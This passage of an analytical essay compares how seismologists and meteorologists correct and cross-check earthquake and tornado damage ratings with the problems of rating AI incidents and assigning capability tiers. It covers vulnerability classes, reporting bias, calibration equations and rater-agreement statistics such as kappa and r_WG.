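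The correction fails when damage is nearly total. If every building in a village is class A and nearly all of them have collapsed, the surveyor can't tell whether the intensity was 10, 11 or 12.

Grünthal works through the example of a village with 180 houses:

| Class | Houses | Undamaged | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 150 | 135 | 10 | 5 |

The intensity is 6, which is defined by grade 1 damage to many buildings of classes A and B and grade 2 damage to a few. Of the 180 houses in the two classes, 40 (22%) have at least grade 1 damage, which counts as many, and 15 (8%) have grade 2 damage, which counts as few. Intensity 7 would require grade 3 damage to many class A houses and grade 2 damage to many class B houses. No class A house has grade 3 damage, and only 5 of the 150 class B houses (3%) have grade 2 damage.

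The surveyor needs the 140 undamaged houses as much as the 40 damaged ones to rate the intensity. If only the damaged houses had been recorded, five of the 15 known class B houses, or 33%, would have grade 2 damage. That counts as "many", so the village would look closer to intensity 7.

The surveyor also has to judge a building's class without relying on the damage. Otherwise the reasoning is circular: the house fell down, so it must have been weak, so the shaking can't have been very strong. Grünthal therefore lists features a surveyor can check separately, such as poor upkeep, an irregular shape or a weak ground floor. A brick building with concrete floors is normally class C, for example, but a weak ground floor makes it B. The weakest buildings in a group often fail first, and Grünthal warns surveyors not to move the whole group down a class for this reason.

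The best way to classify a type of building that the manual doesn't cover is to find a town where it stands beside a familiar type. If many brick buildings there have grade 2 damage, but only a few of the new type do, the intensity is 7 and the new type belongs in class C.

Intensity estimates are much less precise when nobody can inspect the buildings. In 1564 an earthquake struck La Bollène, near Nice, and a local notary wrote that all the walls of the houses had collapsed. Grünthal points out that in old accounts "all" usually means "most", and "collapsed" often means "badly damaged". The houses were probably a mixture of classes A and B, in unknown proportions. Given both uncertainties, the intensity could have been anything from 8 to 10.

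### From many intensities back to one magnitude

*Estimating earthquake location and magnitude from seismic intensity data* (Bakun and Wentworth, 1997) presents a way to find an earthquake's location and magnitude from intensities alone. Bakun and Wentworth calibrated the method on recent California earthquakes with both instrument readings and intensity reports. Seismologists could then apply it to earthquakes that predate instruments.

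The method needs an equation for how intensity falls with distance. *Estimating locations and magnitudes of earthquakes in eastern North America* gives one fitted to 28 earthquakes between Texas and the Grand Banks of Newfoundland:

MMI = 1.41 + 1.68M − 0.00345Δ − 2.08 log Δ

Here MMI is the Modified Mercalli intensity, M is the magnitude and Δ is the distance in kilometres from the epicentre, the point on the surface above the start of the earthquake. The logarithm is to base 10. Solving for M gives

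M = (MMI − 1.41 + 0.00345Δ + 2.08 log Δ) / 1.68.

Suppose three towns, 100, 300 and 500 km from the epicentre, report intensities of 7, 5 and 4 respectively. The first report gives a magnitude of (7 − 1.41 + 0.345 + 4.16) / 1.68 = 6.0. The other two give 5.8 and 5.9, so the average is 5.9.

The epicentre of an old earthquake is also unknown, so the seismologist tries many possible locations and looks for the one where the reports give the most similar magnitudes. If the epicentre in this example had been 300 km from the first town and 100 km from the second, the three towns would give magnitudes of 7.0, 4.8 and 5.9. These differ too much for that location to be a good candidate. *Estimating locations and magnitudes of earthquakes in eastern North America* uses this method to estimate a magnitude of 6.1 for the 1755 earthquake off Cape Ann, Massachusetts.

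The equation treats intensity as an interval scale, with equal steps between grades, although the grades are only verbal descriptions. Some evidence suggests this is reasonable. Users of an older European scale suspected that it skipped a grade between 6 and 7. Grünthal replies that maps would then show an unusually wide gap between places at 6 and places at 7, and that nobody had found one in thirty years. This is a better test of equal steps than AI indices have, because seismologists can check the grades against distance, which they measure separately.

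Estimates of an earthquake's size also need a correction for the ground. Soft sediment can shake much harder than rock at the same distance, so Bakun and Wentworth sorted sites by geology and soil and calculated a correction for each. Grünthal forbids surveyors to reduce an intensity because of soft ground, but the two rules are compatible because they apply at different steps. The surveyor records how strongly the site shook, including any effect of soft ground. The correction comes later, when someone uses the record to estimate the size of the earthquake.

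Averaging many reports reduces random errors, but not an error they all share. If every report is one grade too high, the estimated magnitude is too high by 1/1.68, or about 0.6. An earthquake 0.6 larger releases about eight times as much energy.

### New Madrid

Between December 1811 and February 1812, three very large earthquakes struck the Mississippi valley around New Madrid, Missouri. No seismometer recorded them, so estimates of their magnitude rely heavily on letters, diaries and newspapers. In 1996 the seismologist Arch Johnston estimated the first at magnitude 8.1. Four years later, Susan Hough and colleagues reread the original accounts and estimated 7.2 to 7.3 for that earthquake, and no more than 7.5 for any of the three.

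They had two main reasons. Settlers lived mostly along rivers, on soft sediment that amplifies shaking, so the shaking they felt was not typical of the region. Earlier raters had also assigned damaging intensities to many accounts that did not describe that much damage.

Selective reporting probably pushed the estimates in the same direction, because newspapers were more likely to report a fallen chimney than rattling cups. Hough and Prabhas Pande later looked for this bias in the 2001 earthquake at Bhuj, India, which had both press coverage and a direct damage survey. Intensities based on press accounts were higher overall than those from the survey.

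The argument about New Madrid continued. In 2004 Bakun and Margaret Hopper put the three earthquakes at magnitudes of 7.5 to 7.8. In 2011 Hough and Morgan Page had four experts independently assign intensities to the accounts, applied Bakun and Wentworth's method and got magnitudes of around 7. An earthquake of magnitude 8.1 releases about 45 times as much energy as one of 7.0. So even with a good equation and two centuries to study the evidence, the estimated magnitude depends heavily on how people read the reports and what they assume about the missing ones.

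### Questionnaires and instruments

USGS used to mail questionnaires to postmasters after a widely felt earthquake to find out what had happened in their towns. Since the late 1990s it has put the questions to everyone, on a website called "Did You Feel It?". A program averages the answers for each area into indices and adds them up with fixed weights:

S = 5 × felt + motion + reaction + 2 × stand + 5 × shelf + 2 × picture + 3 × furniture + 5 × damage

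intensity = 3.40 ln S − 4.38

"Felt" is the share of respondents who felt the earthquake. The other terms cover how strong the motion seemed, how people reacted, whether they had trouble standing, and what happened to shelves, pictures, furniture and the building. Suppose everyone in a town felt the earthquake, and the average scores were 3 for motion, 2 for reaction, 1 for shelves, 0.5 for pictures and 0 for the rest. S is then 5 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 1 = 16, and the intensity is 3.40 × ln 16 − 4.38, or about 5. The weights were a choice, but they are public and the program applies them the same way each time.

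A large earthquake can bring in more than 100,000 responses, but even a sample that large can be biased by who chooses to respond. Grünthal discusses a 1979 earthquake at Carlisle, in northern England, after which local newspapers printed a questionnaire. In the western part of the city, 222 people returned it, and 87% of them had felt a vibration. The earthquake came just before four in the morning on the day after Christmas, and people who slept through it had little reason to fill in a form. Grünthal therefore warns that such percentages may not describe the whole population.

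Japan went further and took people out of the process. Observers at weather stations used to judge the intensity from what they felt and saw. For the top grade, 7, surveyors had to establish that more than 30% of the houses in an area had collapsed. After the Kobe earthquake of January 1995 this took days. In April 1996 the Japan Meteorological Agency stopped using human observers and began taking all its intensities from instruments, with the formula

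I = 2 log a + 0.94

where a is the ground acceleration, in centimetres per second squared, that the shaking reaches for a total of 0.3 seconds after filtering. An acceleration of 100 gives 4.94, which falls in the grade called "lower 5". Ten times the acceleration adds two grades.

Instrument readings don't need correcting for weak houses or exaggerated letters, but they also don't show what happened to the houses. Grünthal notes that the relation between peak acceleration and observed intensity has a very large scatter, so the EMS-98 manual contains no conversion table. Japan's scale is now better for quickly locating where the ground shook hardest, but rescuers still have to find out which buildings fell.

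### What AI incident scales record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI and other automated systems. MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 of these incidents and scores their harm from 1 to 5. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model assigns the scores based on the reports. Mylius (2025) introduced this method as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

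The types of harm come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET left severity for future versions, and the MIT team added its own severity criteria, numerical where possible. In a related survey by MIT FutureTech, the top severity level was more than a million deaths for physical harm and at least $100 billion for financial harm.

Each incident gets a separate rating for each type of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data from June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents and ten types of harm. Each type had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. Level 1 can also mean that nobody reported any harm of that type. Giudici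 and colleagues treat the levels as ordinal.

These ratings measure damage, as grades 1 to 5 in EMS-98 do, but they aren't paired with a vulnerability class. For example, the third incident in the database concerns the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the tracker rates it 4 for direct physical harm. The software at fault did something very simple. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and in these crashes the sensor was wrong. The harm was enormous because the software controlled an airliner, so the rating is not evidence that the software was highly capable.

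### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether written criteria could identify the AI incidents that need an international response. They devised eight criteria, taking account of regulation as of April 2026, and applied them to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether several small incidents share a root cause, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether the harm crosses borders and whether the incident was a near miss. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three were discarded.

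One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3. They thought it could have reached 4 to 5 if criminals had found the database first, a danger that a scale of actual harm alone would not show.

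But even a rating of potential harm would not have measured what the agents could do. The potential harm came from an unlocked database and the number of tokens in it, so it would have been the same with much weaker models on the platform.

Two other incidents exposed gaps in the severity scale. In one, people used the Grok image generator to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm among chatbot users. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The scale had no grades for psychological distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both incidents were rated level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for combining the ratings.

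Gomez and colleagues nevertheless escalated both by treating many small harms as one large incident. It isn't entirely clear how they did this, because escalation on severity was supposed to require level 4, and they report that neither incident reached it in any single category. Presumably they judged the combined harm more freely than the written grades allowed. The MIT AI Risk Repository has since added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation to the tracker. That fills part of the gap, but the tracker still rates incidents one at a time and misses harm that builds up over many of them.

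In one of the discarded incidents, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and nobody had confirmed whether AI had helped. AI developers worry about this kind of case more than almost any other. But this incident provided almost no evidence about a model's ability, because the accused already knew some toxicology and the model may have contributed nothing.

### Between ability and harm

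For a given kind of attack, the number of incidents that reach a database is roughly

reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share reported.

Only the success rate depends directly on the model's ability, and it depends on other things as well. Suppose people use model X for 2,000 attacks on small firms with poor security. One attack in a hundred succeeds, and the victims report half of the successes, so the database contains 10 incidents. Others use model Y for 20 attacks on banks. Half succeed, and the banks report all of them, so the database also contains 10 incidents for model Y, even though it is probably far more capable.

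Defences are the closest counterpart to building classes. They vary at least as much as houses do, from a hospital running old software to a hardened browser, and they change faster. A surveyor can visit a street a week after an earthquake and find the damage largely unchanged, but the victim of a cyberattack will try to fix the flaw at once and may never describe it in public.

The user's skill matters because an incident shows what a person and a model did together. A serious attack is much stronger evidence of the model's ability when it comes from a novice than from an expert, who may need little help from the model. Incidents also depend on intent, since a model that could help with a biological weapon will not produce an incident until somebody wants such a weapon.

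Wide use can make a modest problem look huge. At the rate OpenAI disclosed, a chatbot with a hundredth of ChatGPT's users would have about 5,000 people with those risk factors instead of 500,000, but it would be no safer for each user. The 500,000 is evidence about ChatGPT only when compared with the number expected among similar people who don't use it.

Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, and the MIT team warns that this biases the sample. Different people also often see different parts of an incident. Developers may notice a user asking for help with a weapon but never learn what happened next, while the police may find the weapon but not the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and argue for mandatory reporting, because the developers who hold the early evidence have the least incentive to share it.

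### What incidents are good for

Incidents have advantages over tests. They involve real targets and strongly motivated users, who may try things no tester thought of. A model can't succeed in a real attack by memorising test answers. If investigators can establish what the model did, the incident sets a minimum for what it can do with that kind of user, just as a wrecked house sets a minimum for the wind speed.

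The best example among the ten incidents is the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to its own attack tools and used it against organisations in several countries. Because the attackers worked through Anthropic's service, the company had records of what the model did at each stage. It reported about thirty targets and a small number of successful intrusions, which gives a count of failed attempts that most incident reports lack. The attackers still chose the targets and built the surrounding system, so they were partly responsible for the successes.

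The drawbacks are most serious for the decisions that AI tiers are supposed to guide. Incidents happen after release, when the safeguards should already be in place. The absence of incidents is also weak evidence of low capability, because a very capable model may cause none, and safeguards that work prevent the incidents that would show they were needed. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, so those functions would probably cause few incidents even if they were very dangerous.

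Under Grünthal's sensible rule for historical records, a letter writer's statement that there was no damage is valuable evidence, but a failure to mention damage proves nothing unless there is good reason to think the writer would have known of any damage and mentioned it. Similarly, we would learn something about AI from an investigation of a hundred attacked companies that found no successful intrusions, but we learn very little from a year without entries in a voluntary database.

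### The missing data

The corrections that seismologists make all have counterparts for AI, but most of the AI versions would need data that nobody now collects in a usable form.

| Earthquake correction | Data needed for AI | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability class of each building | A rating of each target's defences that doesn't rely on the outcome of the attack | Targets, their insurers and security auditors |
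| Share of buildings left undamaged | Attempts that failed and targets that held out | Developers, for models they host; targets, if they notice |
| Distance from the epicentre | How much the attacker contributed in skill, tools and time | Investigators, sometimes |
| Site correction for soft ground | How many people used the model, and what systems it could reach | Developers and the companies that deploy models |
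| Calibration earthquakes | Incidents with models whose ability someone had also tested directly | Developers and evaluators together |

For models whose weights anyone can download, nobody can count the attempts at all, since people run them on their own machines.

Calibration may be the hardest to supply. The equation for eastern North America came from 28 earthquakes that had both a measured magnitude and reports of the shaking. An AI version would need a fair number of incidents in which the model, attacker and target were all known, plus a direct measure of each model's ability. The relation would also go out of date quickly. Seismologists can apply one equation to earthquakes decades apart because the rock hardly changes, but companies replace their models and patch their systems every few months.

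A more modest approach is to compare incidents in which most of these factors were the same. A surveyor can compare the strength of two building types in the same town without knowing how hard the ground shook. Likewise, if the same group attacks the same kind of target with an old model and then a new one, and succeeds far more often with the new one, the new model is probably better at that kind of attack. An analyst can draw this conclusion without a general scale of defences, but must know how often the group failed.

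Gomez and colleagues propose a related method for harms that occur continuously, such as those among chatbot users. Regulators would set a baseline rate of harm and respond to abnormal rises, as banks do with fraud. A jump after the release of a new model would be a reason to suspect the model if the users and the reporting rules stayed the same, but they seldom do. One study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found that fewer than one in a thousand could seriously weaken a person's ability to think or act independently, and that the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The models changed over that year, but so did the people using them and what they used them for.

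## How far raters disagree

Correcting a rating for a weak house or a poorly defended company takes judgement, so two people may rate the same case differently. The fourth premise of the argument for AI tiers was that raters agree closely enough for the decision at hand. Meteorologists have tested how closely raters agree on tornadoes by showing many people the same damage and comparing their ratings.

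### Six scenes from Spencer

On 30 May 1998 a tornado struck Spencer, South Dakota, and surveyors rated it F4. One of them, Roger Edwards of the Storm Prediction Center, later showed slides of the damage to a conference audience in Lubbock, Texas. *Rating Tornado Damage* (Edwards 2003) dates the session to February 1998, three months before the tornado. Another paper dates it to 1999, which is probably right.

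The audience included forecasters, engineers, storm chasers and people who had never rated damage before. For each of six scenes, they saw several photographs and heard a description, then chose an F rating and gave a reason. They could circle two neighbouring ratings, which Edwards counted as a half.

| Scene | Raters | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House that slid into a mobile home | 64 | 0 | 3 | 1.44 | 0.68 |
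| Flattened house, poorly anchored or unanchored | 64 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.07 | 0.70 |
| Metal shed torn from its anchors | 62 | 1 | 4 | 2.35 | 0.96 |
| Steel grain bins | 62 | 1 | 4 | 2.16 | 0.79 |
| Fire station and water tower | 64 | 1 | 5 | 3.03 | 0.78 |
| Two-storey apartment building | 62 | 2 | 4 | 3.04 | 0.57 |

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically fall from their average. Raters agreed most about the apartment building, a common type of structure, and least about the shed.

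The fire station's ratings varied the most, from F1 to F5. The wind had swept the building off its slab, where only quarter-inch bolts had held it, and had toppled the water tower next door. A car lay in the debris. But the fire trucks inside had hardly any damage, and some gloves still lay on the floor. One rater chose F5 because of the car. Another chose F2 because the building was so poorly anchored that the wind could have lifted it off easily. A third, torn between F3 and F4, would have chosen F5 if the anchoring had been better. The raters had all noticed much the same things but disagreed about how much the bolts, the car and the trucks should count.

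Edwards later repeated the exercise with more than 100 people in Norman, Oklahoma, and with a smaller group, mostly students and faculty, in St. Louis. Edwards and Harmon report in *Lubbock F-Scale Exercise on Spencer, SD Tornado Damage* that ratings of the shed had a standard deviation of 0.93 both times, and ranged from F0 to F5 in Norman. Ratings of the house that slid into a mobile home had a standard deviation of only 0.42 in both places. Three quite different audiences had trouble rating the same shed, so the problem was probably the scale, which gave little guidance on sheds.

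### Fifty-six professionals

Guyer and Shea (2003), in *An Assessment of the Variability in Operational Assignment of F-Scale Damage*, put 13 sets of damage pictures on a website and invited senior staff at all the Weather Service's field offices to rate them. Fifty-six meteorologists replied, about 15% of those invited. The standard deviations of their ratings ranged from 0.49 to 1.20 and averaged 0.73, compared with an average of 0.75 in Lubbock. The comparison is rough because the pictures were different, but it gives no sign that Weather Service staff agreed much more than the Lubbock audience, which included beginners.

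A standard deviation of 0.73 may sound small, but it measures the distance from one rater to the average. If two people rate a scene independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of

√(0.73² + 0.73²) = √2 × 0.73 ≈ 1.03.

Two professionals rating the same scene typically differ by about one category. Suppose half of all raters call a scene F2, a quarter F1 and a quarter F3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71 categories. Two random raters would agree 37.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²), differ by one category 50% of the time and differ by two categories 12.5% of the time. That much disagreement would be much too large for AI tiers, where one category can decide whether a model gets stricter safeguards.

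Guyer and Shea also compared raters by experience. The 18 who had taken part in more than 20 damage surveys had an average standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the 33 who had done fewer. The more experienced group's ratings were also about 0.1 of a category lower on average. Experience seems to reduce disagreement a little, but two experienced raters would still differ by about 0.9 of a category. The sample is small, and those who replied may not be typical.

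### What photographs leave out

Some of the disagreement in these exercises would probably disappear in the field, where surveyors normally have more to go on than a handful of pictures. One of Guyer and Shea's participants wrote that it was "really hard to tell, based on pictures alone", and that the photographs did not show the type of construction or the distance to nearby trees clearly enough. A surveyor at the site can look for nails and anchor bolts, and can compare one house with its neighbours.

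But everyone in an exercise sees the same pictures. In the field, two surveyors may visit different houses, or one may arrive after bulldozers have cleared the damage, which can add disagreement that the exercises don't capture. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Damage also seems harder to identify in images than most other features. In *Labeling Poststorm Coastal Imagery for Machine Learning* (Goldstein, Buscombe and colleagues, 2021), scientists labelling the same images mostly agreed about whether an image showed only water, but disagreed more about whether it showed damage to buildings.

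Few studies compare damage ratings from images with ratings from visits to the same buildings. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compares damage labels from drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The closest earlier work it cites compared a computer's labels for 830 buildings with inspections on the ground, but the labels and inspections used different damage scales.

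### When the border changes the rating

Some disagreement is systematic. If everyone in one office learned to rate from the same strict colleague, their ratings will agree with one another but differ from those of another office.

In *The Consistency of F-Scale Ratings*, Schaefer and Livingston looked for such habits by mapping the shares of tornadoes rated weak, strong and violent in every county. They split the record into three periods. Until 1976, most ratings came from newspaper accounts. From 1977 to 1996, Weather Service offices rated tornadoes, each typically covering a whole state. After that, about 120 local offices rated them.

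In the middle period, the share of strong tornadoes changed abruptly at the border between Missouri and Iowa. There is no physical reason for winds to change there. The break disappeared once the local offices took over, which also suggests that the raters had caused it. A new contrast then appeared between central Oklahoma and southern Kansas.

Schaefer and Livingston warn that real differences in weather may contribute to the differences between offices. Their maps are good evidence that offices differed, but they don't measure by how much, and the last period covers just five years.

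Averaging many ratings reduces random scatter but doesn't remove a consistent difference between offices. Suppose one office rates half a category higher than another on average, while individual raters in both scatter by 0.73 categories. If you compare 100 similar tornadoes from each office, the scatter in the difference between their averages shrinks to about 0.1 (0.73 × √(2/100)). The half-category gap remains however many tornadoes you add.

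AI developers resemble these offices because each rates its own models, using its own thresholds and staff. If one company rates its model High and a rival rates a similar model lower, an outsider can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the raters. To find out, both companies would have to rate the same models, or one evaluator would need access to both so it could rate them itself.

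### The EF scale and earthquakes

All these studies used the original Fujita scale. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the EF scale, although surveyors have used it since 2007. Edwards and colleagues believe the EF scale's detailed guidance lets surveyors apply their judgement more consistently, but accept that it has not removed the subjectivity.

As an example of how much raters could still disagree, they describe a mobile home that a tornado destroyed near Fulton, Missouri, in 2001. Under the EF scale, that damage can support EF1, EF2 or EF3. The trees and a satellite dish beside the home were unharmed, which might justify lowering the rating to EF0. But a small, brief vortex inside the tornado could have hit the home and missed everything else. Without a witness, a surveyor would have to choose among four possible ratings.

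For earthquakes, the closest equivalent to these exercises is the four experts' independent readings of the New Madrid accounts. But old letters are much harder to rate than a street a surveyor can walk down, so this work is weak evidence of how well raters agree on modern intensities.

### Agreement beyond chance

AI researchers usually report agreement as a percentage or as a statistic called kappa. A percentage can make raters look more reliable than they are. If 95% of incidents are minor, two people who label nearly everything "minor" without reading it will agree most of the time.

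Kappa corrects for this. *DisImpact* (2026), a study in which an AI model labelled social media posts about disasters, uses it to compare the model's labels with people's. With P_o as the observed share of agreement and P_e as the share expected by chance,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of the safety of image generators, reports 89.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.719 for one labelling task, and 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.776 for another, on gender bias. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement on the first task and 80% on the second, which is why six more percentage points of agreement raised kappa only slightly.

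Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which doesn't suit tiers. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps, for example 1 for neighbouring tiers and 2 for tiers two steps apart. It equals 1 minus the average charge divided by the average charge expected by chance. Suppose two raters each sort the same 20 models into three tiers:

| | Rater B: tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
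| Rater A: tier 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Tier 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tier 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The raters agree on 12 of the 20 models, or 60%. Each puts 40% of the models in tier 1, 40% in tier 2 and 20% in tier 3, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36%. Ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.375.

In all eight disagreements, the ratings are one tier apart, so the average difference is 8/20 = 0.4 tiers. By chance, the raters would be one tier apart 48% of the time and two tiers apart 16% of the time, for an expected difference of 0.48 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.8 tiers. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

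If four of the eight disagreements had been between tiers 1 and 3, and the totals for each tier had stayed the same, ordinary kappa would still be 0.375. The average penalty would rise to 12/20 = 0.6, and weighted kappa would fall to 0.25.

The weights given to disagreements are a choice, and these weights assume that the step from tier 1 to tier 2 matters as much as the step from tier 2 to tier 3. If strict safeguards start at tier 3, it would be more useful to report how often raters disagree about whether a model belongs at tier 3 or above.

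### What is known about AI raters

Most agreement figures for AI are for small, well-defined labels like those in the image study. Figures are harder to find or interpret for judgements closer to the ones that decide a tier.

*DisImpact* offers a way to check labels such as the severity scores that a language model assigns in MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Three people labelled 150 posts for each combination of disaster and platform, including 50 that all of them saw. Their labels agreed closely with one another, and their consensus agreed closely with a model's labels. But they were identifying the kind of impact a post described, which is probably easier than judging how severe an AI incident was. High agreement between a person and a model would also be less reassuring if both had only the same incomplete news report.

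*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which introduced the ADeLe scales, tests a judgement more like assigning a tier. Five of its authors rated 900 test questions on scales from 0 to 5+, with three people rating each question independently. They then met to discuss any question on which the ratings differed by two or more points, and compared the agreed ratings with GPT-4o's.

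They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance of ratings spread evenly over all the levels. A score above 0.7 generally counts as good. For six levels, the even spread has a variance of (6² − 1)/12, or about 2.92. Guyer and Shea's meteorologists also had six levels to choose from, F0 to F5, and their average standard deviation gives

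r_WG = 1 − 0.73²/2.92 ≈ 0.82.

By this convention, the tornado raters' agreement counts as good, even though two raters typically differed by a whole category. A "good" score alone therefore doesn't show that raters agree closely enough to assign a tier.

Experts on AI risk disagree most about the outcomes that matter most for tiers. The MIT FutureTech survey of 24 AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, see one another's ratings and anonymous reasons, and can then change their minds. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. Ratings of how vulnerable different groups are counted as consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of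 "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

The 60% rule produces part of this contrast. A median of 5, the top of the scale, requires at least half the experts to have chosen 5, which is already close to 60%. A median of 3 is possible even if only a fifth chose 3 and the rest split evenly between 2 and 4. The result is therefore weaker evidence of agreement about extreme cases than it appears.

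The experts typically rated the expected harm as around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without a track record, including dangerous capabilities and misalignment. Their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%, with a 95% interval for that average of 16.9% to 26.4%. Individual estimates varied much more widely.

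Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 company safety policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One researcher gave the initial scores in three of the four areas, and a second gave them in the fourth. Two more reviewed the results, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This probably improved the scores, but it can't show how far the four would have differed working separately.

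Raters can give different scores without disagreeing if they are rating different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues rated only what the published policies promise, while AI Lab Watch also considered safety research and other practices. This difference in scope may explain most of the gap for Meta.

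In dangerous-capability trials, a program can check whether an attack on a browser works, but an expert has to grade a written laboratory plan. Even random grading mistakes distort an uplift trial. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% with it, and graders wrongly fail one in ten good plans and wrongly pass one in ten bad ones. The measured rates would be 18% and 34%, so the model's measured benefit would fall from 20 points to 16. Readers therefore need to know how often two graders agreed when they graded the same plans without knowing which group wrote them.

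Calculating agreement between raters requires at least two separate ratings of the same model. The tier decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide these, because advisers discuss the evidence and the leadership makes one decision. OpenAI published no agreement figure for Astra. MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1 comes fairly close to a second rating, but the reviewers had only the public evidence and already knew Anthropic's conclusion.

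### Training, rules and teams

Both tornado studies recommended more training. Edwards wanted a course of at least a week for field meteorologists, and Guyer and Shea wanted online exercises designed with engineers. The National Weather Service's *Post-Storm Damage Surveying* page now lists three courses, including one on the EF scale. It's hard to say how much these courses help without repeating the earlier rating exercises. Experienced raters had only a small advantage, which suggests that training won't remove most of the disagreement.

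Training also can't settle disagreements about values. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed about vulnerability mostly because the facts were uncertain, but about responsibility mostly because they held different views on who ought to act. Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a small increase in a novice's chance of making a weapon is "meaningful".

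Fixed rules remove more of the rater's discretion. Schaefer and Livingston suggested decision-tree software that surveyors could carry with them. The International Fujita scale partly does this. *International Fujita (IF) Scale*, from the European Severe Storms Laboratory, gives one rating for each combination of indicator and degree of damage, so two surveyors who agree on both will reach the same rating.

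But raters who follow the same rule can agree and still be wrong. A rule that every destroyed mobile home is EF2 would have settled the Fulton case without showing how hard the wind blew. AI tests with fixed cut-offs have the same weakness, and Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because such tests might miss new dangers. Rules seem most useful for the early steps, such as how to score refusals, where evaluators have no good reason to differ.

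Edwards proposed a single team of meteorologists and engineers for the whole United States, which would address the differences between offices. McCarthy made a similar proposal for standing teams in *NWS Tornado Surveys and the Impact on the National Tornado Database*, but noted that the country has nearly 1,200 tornadoes a year, too many to survey them all. The Weather Service can send a Quick Response Team of wind damage experts to selected events, according to Lenning's *Post Storm Damage Assessment*. Canada has fewer tornadoes, and its Northern Tornadoes Project aims to assess all of them, according to *Damage Surveying Methods for Canadian Severe Wind Events* (Jaffe, Elliott and colleagues, 2025).

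Having one outside team do all the ratings may work better for AI than for tornadoes, because only a few companies build the most capable models. But the team's own habits would then affect every rating, and there would be no other team's ratings to reveal them. A second team could guard against this by independently rating a few of the same models each year.

### Recorded grounds and separate votes

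Written reasons show why raters disagree and let someone else revise a rating later, but they don't make raters agree. McCarthy describes a tornado in Xenia, Ohio, in 2000, which surveyors rated F4 because all the walls of one house were down. McCarthy thought the upper floor of the house across the street might have fallen on it, and that the damage looked more like F3. The official record did not say how well the house was built, so a later reader could not use it to check the rating.

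Edwards wanted every entry in the tornado record to give the source of the rating, such as a site survey or a newspaper report. The Storm Prediction Center advises surveyors to record the basis for the rating, the hours they spent and their names. For AI, Stelling and colleagues have shown that much fuller records are practical by publishing a quotation and their reasoning for each of 780 scores. A reader who thinks Meta's 21% is too high can find the specific scores they disagree with.

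With little extra effort, companies could ask several people to rate a model separately before they meet, and then publish the ratings. The EF elicitation panel's individual estimates are still useful twenty years later because Texas Tech published them. Taking the median of separate ratings also reduces scatter. If a quarter of qualified raters would put a model one tier too low, the median of three independent raters would be too low about 16% of the time, and the median of five about 10%.

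These figures assume that the raters are independent. Colleagues who built the model together, use the same tests and know the release date may be biased in the same direction, so adding more of them would help much less. At least some raters should therefore come from outside the company and see the same confidential evidence as the insiders.

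## Systematic errors in tornado ratings

Surveyors can agree closely and still all be wrong, for example if the wind speeds in the EF scale are too low. The fifth premise of the argument for AI tiers was that occasional direct measurements can expose such errors. Tornado researchers have these measurements, mostly from truck-mounted radars.

### Ratings compared with radar

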